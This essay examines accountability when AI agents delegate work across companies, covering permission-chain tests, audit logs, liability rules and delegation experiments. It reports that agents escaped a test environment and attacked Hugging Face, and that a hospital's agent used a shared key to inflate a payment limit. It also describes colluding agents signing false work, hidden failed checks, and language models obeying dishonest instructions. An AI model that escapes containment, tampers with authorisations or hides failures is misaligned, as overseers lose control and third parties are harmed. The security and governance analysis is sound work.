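Donno and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested permission checks on A2A using a fictional insurance claim. A client's request passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own requests. A separate document carried the authorisation along the chain, which specified the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the treatment and the agents involved. Single-use numbers prevented anyone from submitting the same request or authorisation twice.

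The system rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. Five of them tested much the same thing, since each changed one detail of the authorisation and the same hash comparison caught them all. Donno and colleagues also ran five of the conditions 100 times each, and the system rejected every attempt. But they point out that these repetitions show only that the software behaves consistently, not how often it would stop other kinds of attack.

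In the condition that passed the check, the researchers added permission to approve the reimbursement to what the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent. The check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order in the delegation path, but it didn't compare permissions from one hop to the next. The result shows that permissions can grow along a path even when the agents and their order are correct. Because the researchers tested only a single component, it doesn't show that an outsider without the necessary key could have fooled the whole system.

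In a separate experiment, a more serious problem arose because all the components that created or checked the authorisation shared one secret key, so the hospital's agent had it too. That agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the protective code, and signed the request with its own genuine key. The altered request passed every check, including the insurer's, because the code showed only that somebody with the shared key had produced the document, not that the amount was unchanged.

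A chain of signed statements would have prevented this, because the hospital's agent couldn't have signed in the name of whoever set the €120 limit. Macaroons would have prevented it too, since they use the same kind of code without giving the agents the original key. Even then, a mistake at the first hop could have become the official limit, because in the experiment the patient's agent wrote the authorisation, not the client.

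The checks took a median of only 5.1 milliseconds, not counting network time, and increased the size of the data from 513 to 3,870 bytes. However, the researchers fixed the path in advance and left out revocation and key distribution, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work if B chose C during the job.

### Valid signatures on unverified work

The permission chain shows who authorised C to open the file, and C's signature shows who produced the answer. As with a signed attestation, neither is evidence that the answer is right. Zhou writes that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity", and neither the permission chain nor the signature shows whether C ran the model it advertises or a cheaper one.

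Zhou proposes using replay to check what an agent ran. A verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded input, with the same settings, and compares the two outputs. Hardware that certifies which program ran would provide stronger evidence, but most language model providers don't offer it.

Zhou then proves that if one agent in a chain can't be verified in any such way, all later work lacks verified provenance, however carefully somebody checks the agents that follow. In the contract review, answers travel from C to B to A. If nobody can verify C's computation, replaying B's work may show that B processed C's answer faithfully, but not that the answer came from the model C declared. The same problem affects A's review and anything based on it.

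This follows almost directly from Zhou's definitions, and it concerns where an answer came from, not whether it is true. A lawyer who reads clause 14 can establish what it means without knowing which model C used. Zhou similarly recommends a checkpoint after an unverifiable agent, where a person reviews the work, certified hardware runs it, or somebody runs it twice. Replay can confirm where an answer came from even when the answer is wrong.

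Replay also requires a model that gives nearly the same output each time. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and scored how closely their repeated outputs matched, character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Zhou recommends using the more reproducible models in the middle of a chain and the others only at its ends. This works only if the last agent's output goes no further. In the contract review, C is at the end of the chain of permissions, but its answer goes back to B and then to A, so an unverifiable model would do as much damage there as anywhere else.

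Contracts are hard to check by replay because they are prose, and even the right model may phrase things differently the second time. Zhou therefore accepts a match as low as 0.10 for prose. But outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average, so a substitute model could often pass. Zhou also combines four measures of similarity, which should make this less likely.

If replay works, spot checks can limit how often an agent fails undetected. When 50 randomly chosen jobs all pass, the buyer can be 99 per cent confident that no more than about 9 per cent of the agent's jobs would fail. With 200 jobs, the limit is about 2.3 per cent. This assumes that the agent can't tell in advance which jobs will be replayed.

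### How much of the chain a log recovers

When something goes wrong, an auditor needs to trace each action back to the buyer. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a system's records allow this. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, from the agent that acted back to the originator. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor can recover per action, starting with the agent that acted.

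For example, suppose a review involves ten relevant actions, six by C, three by B and one by A. The full chains back to the buyer contain four parties for C's actions, three for B's and two for A's, counting the buyer. If an auditor can use the log to trace all of A's and B's actions to the buyer, but C's only as far as B, completeness is 0.4. The depth is (6 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 10, or 2.3, out of a possible 3.5.

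The depth count stops at the first missing name. If the entry for one of C's actions names A and the buyer but leaves out B, the recovered depth for that action is only one. A missing name close to the action therefore lowers the depth more than one further up. Depth is also misleading on its own. If A did everything itself and the log was perfect, completeness would be 1, but the depth would be only 2, lower than in the example. Both measures require knowing the true chains, so they are more useful for testing a system in advance than for investigating a real dispute.

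If a log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from it whether legal approved the annex, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues call such a question undecidable, which is different from finding that the agent broke the rule.

They also rank logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Logs at the next level only allow new entries. At the third level, every entry contains a hash of the one before, and at the highest, logs are signed so that an outsider can verify them. Signing an old log can only show that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

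A system that protects well may still attribute actions poorly. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and produces signed, linked records, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. These records identify the agent that made the call and its session, but not all the agents that delegated the task. In the contract review, they would prove that C opened the annex but wouldn't show that A had asked B for the work.

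If the logs are missing, investigators may still be able to work out which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly alters each agent's choice of words to leave a hidden statistical signature. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, its score for identifying agents fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. That could give investigators a lead, but it is far too low to settle a dispute.

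### A linked record and its auditor

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a record that follows the task. The user signs an opening message containing the task, a deadline and a list of agents that may work on it. Each agent then adds a signed message with its result, the remaining work, the name of the next agent and a hash of the previous message. Changing, removing or reordering earlier messages breaks the hash links, so B can't secretly rewrite its instructions to C after a dispute begins.

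Each agent receives the whole record so far, so it can check every earlier signature before it starts. The extra time is negligible compared with the time the models take. But C's company would also receive the buyer's original request and everything A and B had written. Zhou's record stores hashes instead of the messages, which is more private, but an auditor then has to obtain the originals from the agents.

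When the user suspects a problem, an auditor program first checks the signatures, links, deadline and list of permitted agents. Then a language model reads a summary of each step, including the task an agent received, what it did and what it delegated. The model then attributes the problem to one agent.

Laws and colleagues tested this with 13 kinds of attack on the accuracy, cost and confidentiality of the agents' work. On average, the system included the malicious agent among those it blamed 98 per cent of the time. The lowest rate for any kind of attack was 83 per cent. For four kinds, the agents' own checks exposed the problem during the task but could only narrow its source down to two agents, one of which was innocent. Average precision, which gives half credit when the system blames two agents, was therefore 83 per cent.

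These results are impressive for finding a culprit, but they don't show that the auditor can tell whether there is one. It was told that an attack had taken place, and the test included no harmless records. If an auditor that always names somebody were used as a routine monitor, and only ten of the 1,000 reviews it examined involved an attack, it would accuse an innocent agent 990 times. The auditor should be used only after other evidence has raised suspicion, as Laws and colleagues intend.

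The tests also used malicious agents, not honest ones that made mistakes. With instructions adapted from a benchmark for ordinary failures, the auditor identified the attacker only 64 per cent of the time across seven kinds of attack, compared with 96 per cent with instructions written for this purpose. The wording of the instructions therefore matters a great deal, and the auditor may not do as well at finding out who misread clause 14.

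The guarantees assume that malicious agents don't collude, users are honest, the auditor is trustworthy, messages between honest agents arrive unchanged, and every public key belongs to the agent it is supposed to. The first assumption is the hardest to accept for companies that do business with each other. If B and C collude, C can sign a false answer and B can sign a statement that it checked the answer. Every signature and link would be valid, and an auditor without access to the annex might have no reason to doubt either agent.

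Even without collusion, the record can't settle every disagreement. Suppose C rejects a message from B, saying the signature is invalid. Either B sent a bad message or C is lying about it, and the auditor can't tell which, so it blames both. If, over many jobs, the auditor also blames B together with A, and later B together with D, B is the most likely culprit. But the buyer may have only one disputed contract and two suspects, in which case the agreements between the companies determine who pays.

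## Assigning responsibility when a delegatee fails

Suppose C misread clause 14 and reported that the supplier would cover a certain kind of loss, when the buyer's firm must. B copied the mistake into its list, A copied it into the review, and the firm signed. A year later the firm has to pay €100,000 that it could have negotiated away. Three separate companies run A, B and C. The execution records are complete and nobody disputes what happened, but the companies still have to settle who bears the loss.

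### Full liability at every hop

Under the recursive scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, the buyer claims the whole €100,000 from A's company, which claims it from B's, which claims it from C's. If every claim succeeds, C's company bears the entire loss.

The rule is most useful to the buyer when C can't pay. If C's company has only €10,000, B's company loses the other €90,000. If nobody can find out who runs C, B's company loses the full €100,000. The loss falls on the lowest identifiable party in the chain that has the money, which here is B's company, the party that chose to deal with C.

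This gives B a reason to care about C's finances as well as its accuracy. Economists call a party that can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof", and such a party takes too few precautions. Say a second reading of each annex would cost C €1,000 and cut the chance of a €100,000 loss from 5 to 1 per cent. The reading would prevent €4,000 of losses on average, but C has only €10,000 to lose, so it would save only €400 and won't do it. Under full liability, B would save the other €3,600, so it would gain by paying C to do the second reading, provided B can tell whether C has done it.

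Liability caps can undo much of this. Commercial contracts often limit what a supplier owes, and smaller fees tend to come with lower limits. Suppose A's company owes the buyer at most €50,000, B's owes A's at most €20,000, and C's owes B's at most €500. If C's company makes a mistake that costs the buyer €50,000, A's company ends up bearing €30,000 of the loss, B's €19,500 and C's €500. Each company is fully answerable on paper for the work below it, but the one that made the mistake bears only 1% of the loss.

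Recourse also depends on whose mistake it was. If C read the wrong version of the annex because B's handoff left out the amendment, B is still responsible to A but has no good claim against C. Deciding whether B or C was at fault requires a record of what each agent had to do. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) rates four types of decision system on six kinds of evidence that an investigator needs. Systems built from fixed rules produce five of the six by design, while systems in which agents delegate freely produce none. Among other gaps, freely delegating systems don't record the limits of each agent's mandate. These are one author's ratings, and they exclude systems whose delegation follows a fixed pattern.

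Tomašev and colleagues add a deposit to make sure some money is available. The delegatee pays a bond into escrow (an account neither side controls) before it starts. The delegator has a set period to dispute the work, and must put up a matching bond to do so. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Once the period ends, a newly discovered error affects only the delegatee's reputation. A deposit like this would suit a task whose mistakes show up within days. In the contract review, C would have had its bond back for most of a year by the time the error was found.

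### A working law on subcontractors

The European Union already applies a version of this rule to personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the contract folder contains details of the supplier's staff, the buyer's firm is probably the controller and A's company its processor.

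Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned change of subcontractors and give it a chance to object. The processor must also bind its subcontractor to the same data protection obligations. If the subcontractor breaks them, the first processor "shall remain fully liable to the controller". A's company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that B's or C's was at fault.

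The law also addresses cases where C can't be identified. In a 2024 opinion on chains of processors, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, advised that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor readily available, however far down the chain. That is much stricter than what happens when an agent picks a helper from a public directory during a job.

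Someone whose data leaks has no agreement with any of these companies, so Article 82 of the GDPR gives that person a separate right to compensation. Any controller or processor that bears some responsibility for the damage must pay the full amount, and can then recover from each of the others the share that matches its responsibility. A company that proves it was in no way responsible pays nothing.

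Article 28 would apply if C leaked the annex, but not if C misread who indemnifies whom. In the second case, the buyer can rely only on the terms it negotiated with A's company.

### Dividing responsibility by delegated share

A second approach gives every party a fraction of the responsibility. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) calculates these fractions from how much decision authority each party hands over. A share of 0 means the delegatee only makes recommendations, and a share of 1 means it acts without review. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the share of that authority it kept. The last agent keeps all the authority it receives.

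Suppose the buyer delegates 0.9 of the decision to A, A passes 0.8 of its share to B, and B passes 0.5 of its share to C.

| Party | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| C | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Total for the agents | | 0.90 |
| Buyer | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Total with the buyer | | 1.00 |

Sun claims that the agents' weights always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.9. All the terms in the sum cancel except the first delegated share, where the printed proof has a 1. An appendix fixes this for a chain with one agent by setting that agent's weight to 1, but the same problem affects longer chains. The better fix is to include the originator in the sum, who kept a tenth of the authority and therefore has a weight of 0.10.

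Sun also proves a ceiling on any single agent's weight. For a three-agent chain with a largest share of 0.9 and a largest weight of 0.36, the ceiling is 0.999, so it hardly constrains the weights. One step of the proof is also wrong, but the ceiling holds because no agent's weight can exceed the first delegated share. Sun hasn't yet published experiments. The planned test of the ceiling on 10,000 random chains wouldn't reveal the error in the total because it checks only the largest weight.

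With the repair, the buyer's firm would bear €10,000 of the loss, A's company €18,000, and B's and C's companies €36,000 each. It seems fair that B pays something for relying on C. But the weights reflect who had a say in the decision, which is a poor guide to who made the mistake. They depend only on shares fixed before the work began, so they would be the same if C had read the annex perfectly and B had left out the amendment.

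The shares are also hard to define for this kind of task. Sun describes partial delegation as blending the agent's action with a default one, which makes sense for an investment portfolio but not for a contract clause, since B can't partly accept that the supplier indemnifies the buyer.

More worryingly, a delegator can lower its own weight by delegating more. If B hands C 0.9 of its authority instead of 0.5, B's weight drops from 0.36 to about 0.07 and C's rises to about 0.65. B could even pass all its authority to a shell company it owns, which then passes half to C. B's weight would then be zero and the shell's 0.36. Any real scheme would have to treat companies under common ownership as one party and set a minimum weight for whoever chose the next agent.

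C's insolvency is a problem here too. If C's company can pay only €10,000 of its €36,000, the buyer bears the missing €26,000 unless the rules say otherwise. If C can't be found, the buyer loses €46,000 in total. The parties could agree to divide C's unpaid share among the others in proportion to their weights. If C were missing, the buyer would then bear about €15,600, A's company €28,100 and B's company €56,300.

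### Stopping before the next hop

Both of these rules assign responsibility after the damage, whereas a liability firebreak forces a decision before the work moves on. Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent, at a point fixed in advance by contract, either to assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or to stop and ask the human for a new transfer of authority.

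Suppose the firebreak applies when B wants to bring in C, and A must choose. If A's company accepts the liability, the buyer has one firm to claim from and doesn't need to know anything about C. Tomašev and colleagues call this liability "non-transitive", which suggests that A's company can't pass the loss on to B's. But they also compare it to insurance, and insurers can usually recover money from whoever caused a loss. The contract would have to specify whether A's company can recover from B's. If it can, the result is the same as under full liability at every hop, except that somebody had to consider the risk first.

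A's company should account for this liability in its price. If an error by C causes a €100,000 loss in one review out of 100, accepting the liability costs A's company an average of €1,000 per review. If its fee is €200, it should refuse the liability and ask the buyer to pay more, forbid the use of C, or take the risk. Under the other rules, A's company might accept the same risk for €200 without noticing.

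The second option can be unfair to the buyer, who may click "approve" on a request to use C while knowing nothing about C. If the agreement treats this click as acceptance of the risk, A's company has shifted the whole loss to the buyer at no cost to itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. A request for authority should therefore state who runs C, what C will do, and whom the buyer could still claim from.

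The table compares the rules, assuming no caps on liability. In the last row, the buyer has approved C, released the other two companies from liability for C's errors, and kept a direct claim against C's company.

| Who bears the €100,000 | C's company can pay | It has only €10,000 | Nobody can identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability at every hop | C 100,000 | B 90,000, C 10,000 | B 100,000 |
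| Divided by weight | Buyer 10,000, A 18,000, B 36,000, C 36,000 | Buyer 36,000, A 18,000, B 36,000, C 10,000 | Buyer 46,000, A 18,000, B 36,000 |
| Firebreak, A accepts without recourse | A 100,000 | A 100,000 | A 100,000 |
| Firebreak, buyer approves | C 100,000 | Buyer 90,000, C 10,000 | Buyer 100,000 |

For a buyer with one contract and no leverage over B or C, full liability at every hop is the best default, with a firebreak before any irreversible task. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter firebreaks for such tasks, which include sending an email or making a trade. Dividing liability by weight is more useful for settling accounts between companies that all contributed to the failure, and only after someone has adjusted the weights for fault.

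### Who stands behind an agent

"C pays" above means that C's company pays. The agent has no bank account unless somebody gives it one, and even then the money belongs to someone else.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why responsibility matters for more than compensation. A scientist deciding whether to hide a failed check to make a simulation finish knows that discovery could end their career, and that knowledge affects the decision. An AI agent doing the same job has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but these are changes to equipment, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

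DeBardeleben argues that an agent may predict that a shortcut will cause trouble later and still take it, because the agent has no future of its own to protect. Developers might one day build agents that care about their reputation or continued operation, but DeBardeleben doubts that this would help, since such an agent would also have a motive to hide its mistakes and resist being switched off.

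The threat of a lawsuit affects an agent only through what its company does beforehand. A sceptic can object that the agent need not be accountable itself, because the law holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible for an autopilot, and a liable company will take care. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, including that the model should not become a legal person. Even so, liability has no effect when C reads clause 14 unless C's company has responded to its potential €100,000 loss by adding a second reading or blocking uncertain answers. Liability law affects C's company as it does any other firm, but a human contract reader would also have had something to lose.

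This only works if someone can find the company. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that every agent in a market have a unique cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The link would extend to agents that other agents create, so B couldn't create a C with no owner. An agent would also have to deposit collateral before taking on high-stakes work. The collateral would go to the harmed party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

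The stake penalizes the owner, and it works only if it's large enough. If C's company deposits €5,000, the buyer can be sure of recovering only that much. Compulsory insurance could cover far more. The 2025 paper also gives insurers a supervisory role, because they could charge risky agents more or refuse to cover them, and agents without cover couldn't enter the market. Insurers would need loss data to set those prices, and there can't be much yet for chains of agents from different companies.

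The same paper uses company law as a model for harm that many agents cause together, since the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity without anyone working out which employee did what. This model fits a group of agents under one owner, but it fits A, B and C less well because their three owners never agreed to form anything together. Company law also created limited liability, which is one reason C's company can owe €100,000 and have only €10,000.

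### How delegation changes conduct

The rules so far assume that people respond to money. Experiments suggest that delegating also changes how people behave and whom others blame.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a stranger. Some decided themselves, while others hired another participant to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Those hiring didn't have to ask for a selfish split because they could choose agents who shared little, which gave agents who wanted to be hired a reason to share little. A buyer who always picks the cheapest contract reader might similarly get careless work without asking for it.

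*Shifting the Blame* (Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment on who gets blamed for a delegated decision. In groups of four, the first player could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay to reduce the other players' earnings. When the second player chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on that player, even though the first had delegated the decision and earned just as much from it. First players delegated more often when punishment was possible, so it seems that many of them expected this.

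Nils Köbis and colleagues extended this research to AI in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, the main task was to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about half when they chose examples for it to learn from, and 12 to 16 per cent when they only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

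People cheated more when they could get the result they wanted without spelling it out. This is worrying for delegation chains, in which most instructions are goals. Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than human agents did, 93 per cent of the time compared with 42 per cent in the die task, and 61 per cent compared with 26 per cent in a tax-reporting task. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

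All three studies tested a single hop, so they can't show whether a second or third delegation weakens people's sense of responsibility further, or whether most of the change happens at the first. A 1974 experiment by Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann comes a little closer. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, some participants passed on the order to give electric shocks and others pressed the switch. Of those who passed on the order, 54 per cent continued to the end, compared with 28 per cent of those who pressed the switch. Passing on the order seems to have made it easier to go along. But the experiment compared positions in a chain of fixed length, and the people in the middle of an agent chain may not know they are in one.

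These results weaken the case for dividing responsibility by delegated share. People already tend to behave less well when they delegate and to escape some of the blame, and weighting responsibility by share would reward them financially for doing so. Full liability at every hop counters this tendency, but it may strike people as unfair if they share the instinct of Bartling and Fischbacher's participants that whoever made the final choice should be held responsible.

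### Approvals that nobody has time to understand

In many organisations, the person who signs off on a decision is supposed to be responsible for it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that the signature becomes meaningless once agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. Their example is software development, where agents write code, automated tests check it and a human approves it.

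Romanchuk and Bondar separate authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to reconstruct in the time available what is being decided and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. If agents generate decisions at rate *G* and a person can properly verify them at rate *H*, the person can keep up while *G* is at most *H*. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, which depends on the work, they say review becomes a formality in which the reviewer sees that the tests passed and signs. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, but the tests turn out to rest on an agent's report that it had finished, and nobody in the chain understood the decision they let through.

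This goes further than approval fatigue, because it would happen even to a reviewer who never got tired. Romanchuk and Bondar expect more automated tests to make people read even less of the code, since reviewers get more passing results to look at and no more time. On this view, extra tests can improve the code while leaving fewer people who understand it.

The argument rests on five conditions: agents can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, every decision needs formal human approval, nobody owns decisions in batches, the organisation values speed over depth, and authority attaches to individual decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and say that none are needed, because the conclusion follows from the conditions. That is largely true of the basic gap between *G* and *H*, but not of the claims that review collapses suddenly past a threshold or that more tests lead to less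 reading. Those claims concern how people behave, and an organisation could check them by recording which files reviewers open before they sign.

The conditions also leave out the way most large organisations already handle responsibility. A bank's head of payments answers for millions of transfers she hasn't looked at. She needs to understand how the system fails, how often, and when to stop it. Suppose the head of legal who gets 30 clauses a day, and can review only six properly, picks those six at random instead of signing all 30. After 20 working days, she has read 120 of 600 clauses. If 7 per cent of the clauses contain mistakes, her estimate of the rate will usually be within about four percentage points. She can't vouch for the clauses she hasn't read, but she can judge whether the chain is good enough to use and answer for that decision.

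Romanchuk and Bondar list three options when agents outpace reviewers. An organisation can make someone responsible for whole batches or systems and accept that some individual errors will get through. It can slow the agents to a speed that reviewers can match. Or it can openly let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Their argument is therefore best read as a case against individual sign-offs at high volume, and it doesn't show that responsibility must disappear as agents get faster.

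The head of legal owns a batch in name only if she can't pause the chain, pay for the sampling or reject a supplier. She would take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. The owner of 600 clauses may also not know why the chain got clause 14 wrong. She can find out afterwards by reading the clause and the handoffs, which takes an hour for one disputed clause but would have been impossible for all 600. An explanation after the fact is probably enough when money can repair the loss, but if an action can't be undone, somebody needs to understand it before it is taken.

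### When the victim is outside the chain

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. According to an Associated Press headline cited by DeBardeleben, OpenAI blamed the event on its models "going rogue".

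DeBardeleben objects that this misplaces the responsibility. On the available evidence, the agents kept pursuing the goal they had been given, to do well on the benchmark. No human directed each step, but OpenAI decided to tell the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduce its tendency to refuse them, and rely on containment that failed. Hugging Face's weaknesses contributed to the intrusion, which might matter when dividing the cost, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

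The three rules would have been little help to Hugging Face, because each starts with the originator and follows the agreements down. Another company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had no delegator to claim from and had never been asked to approve the risk. It would have to rely on general law, as someone whose data leaks relies on Article 82 of the GDPR. The buyer's supplier could be in the same position if C broke into the supplier's document store while looking for a missing annex.
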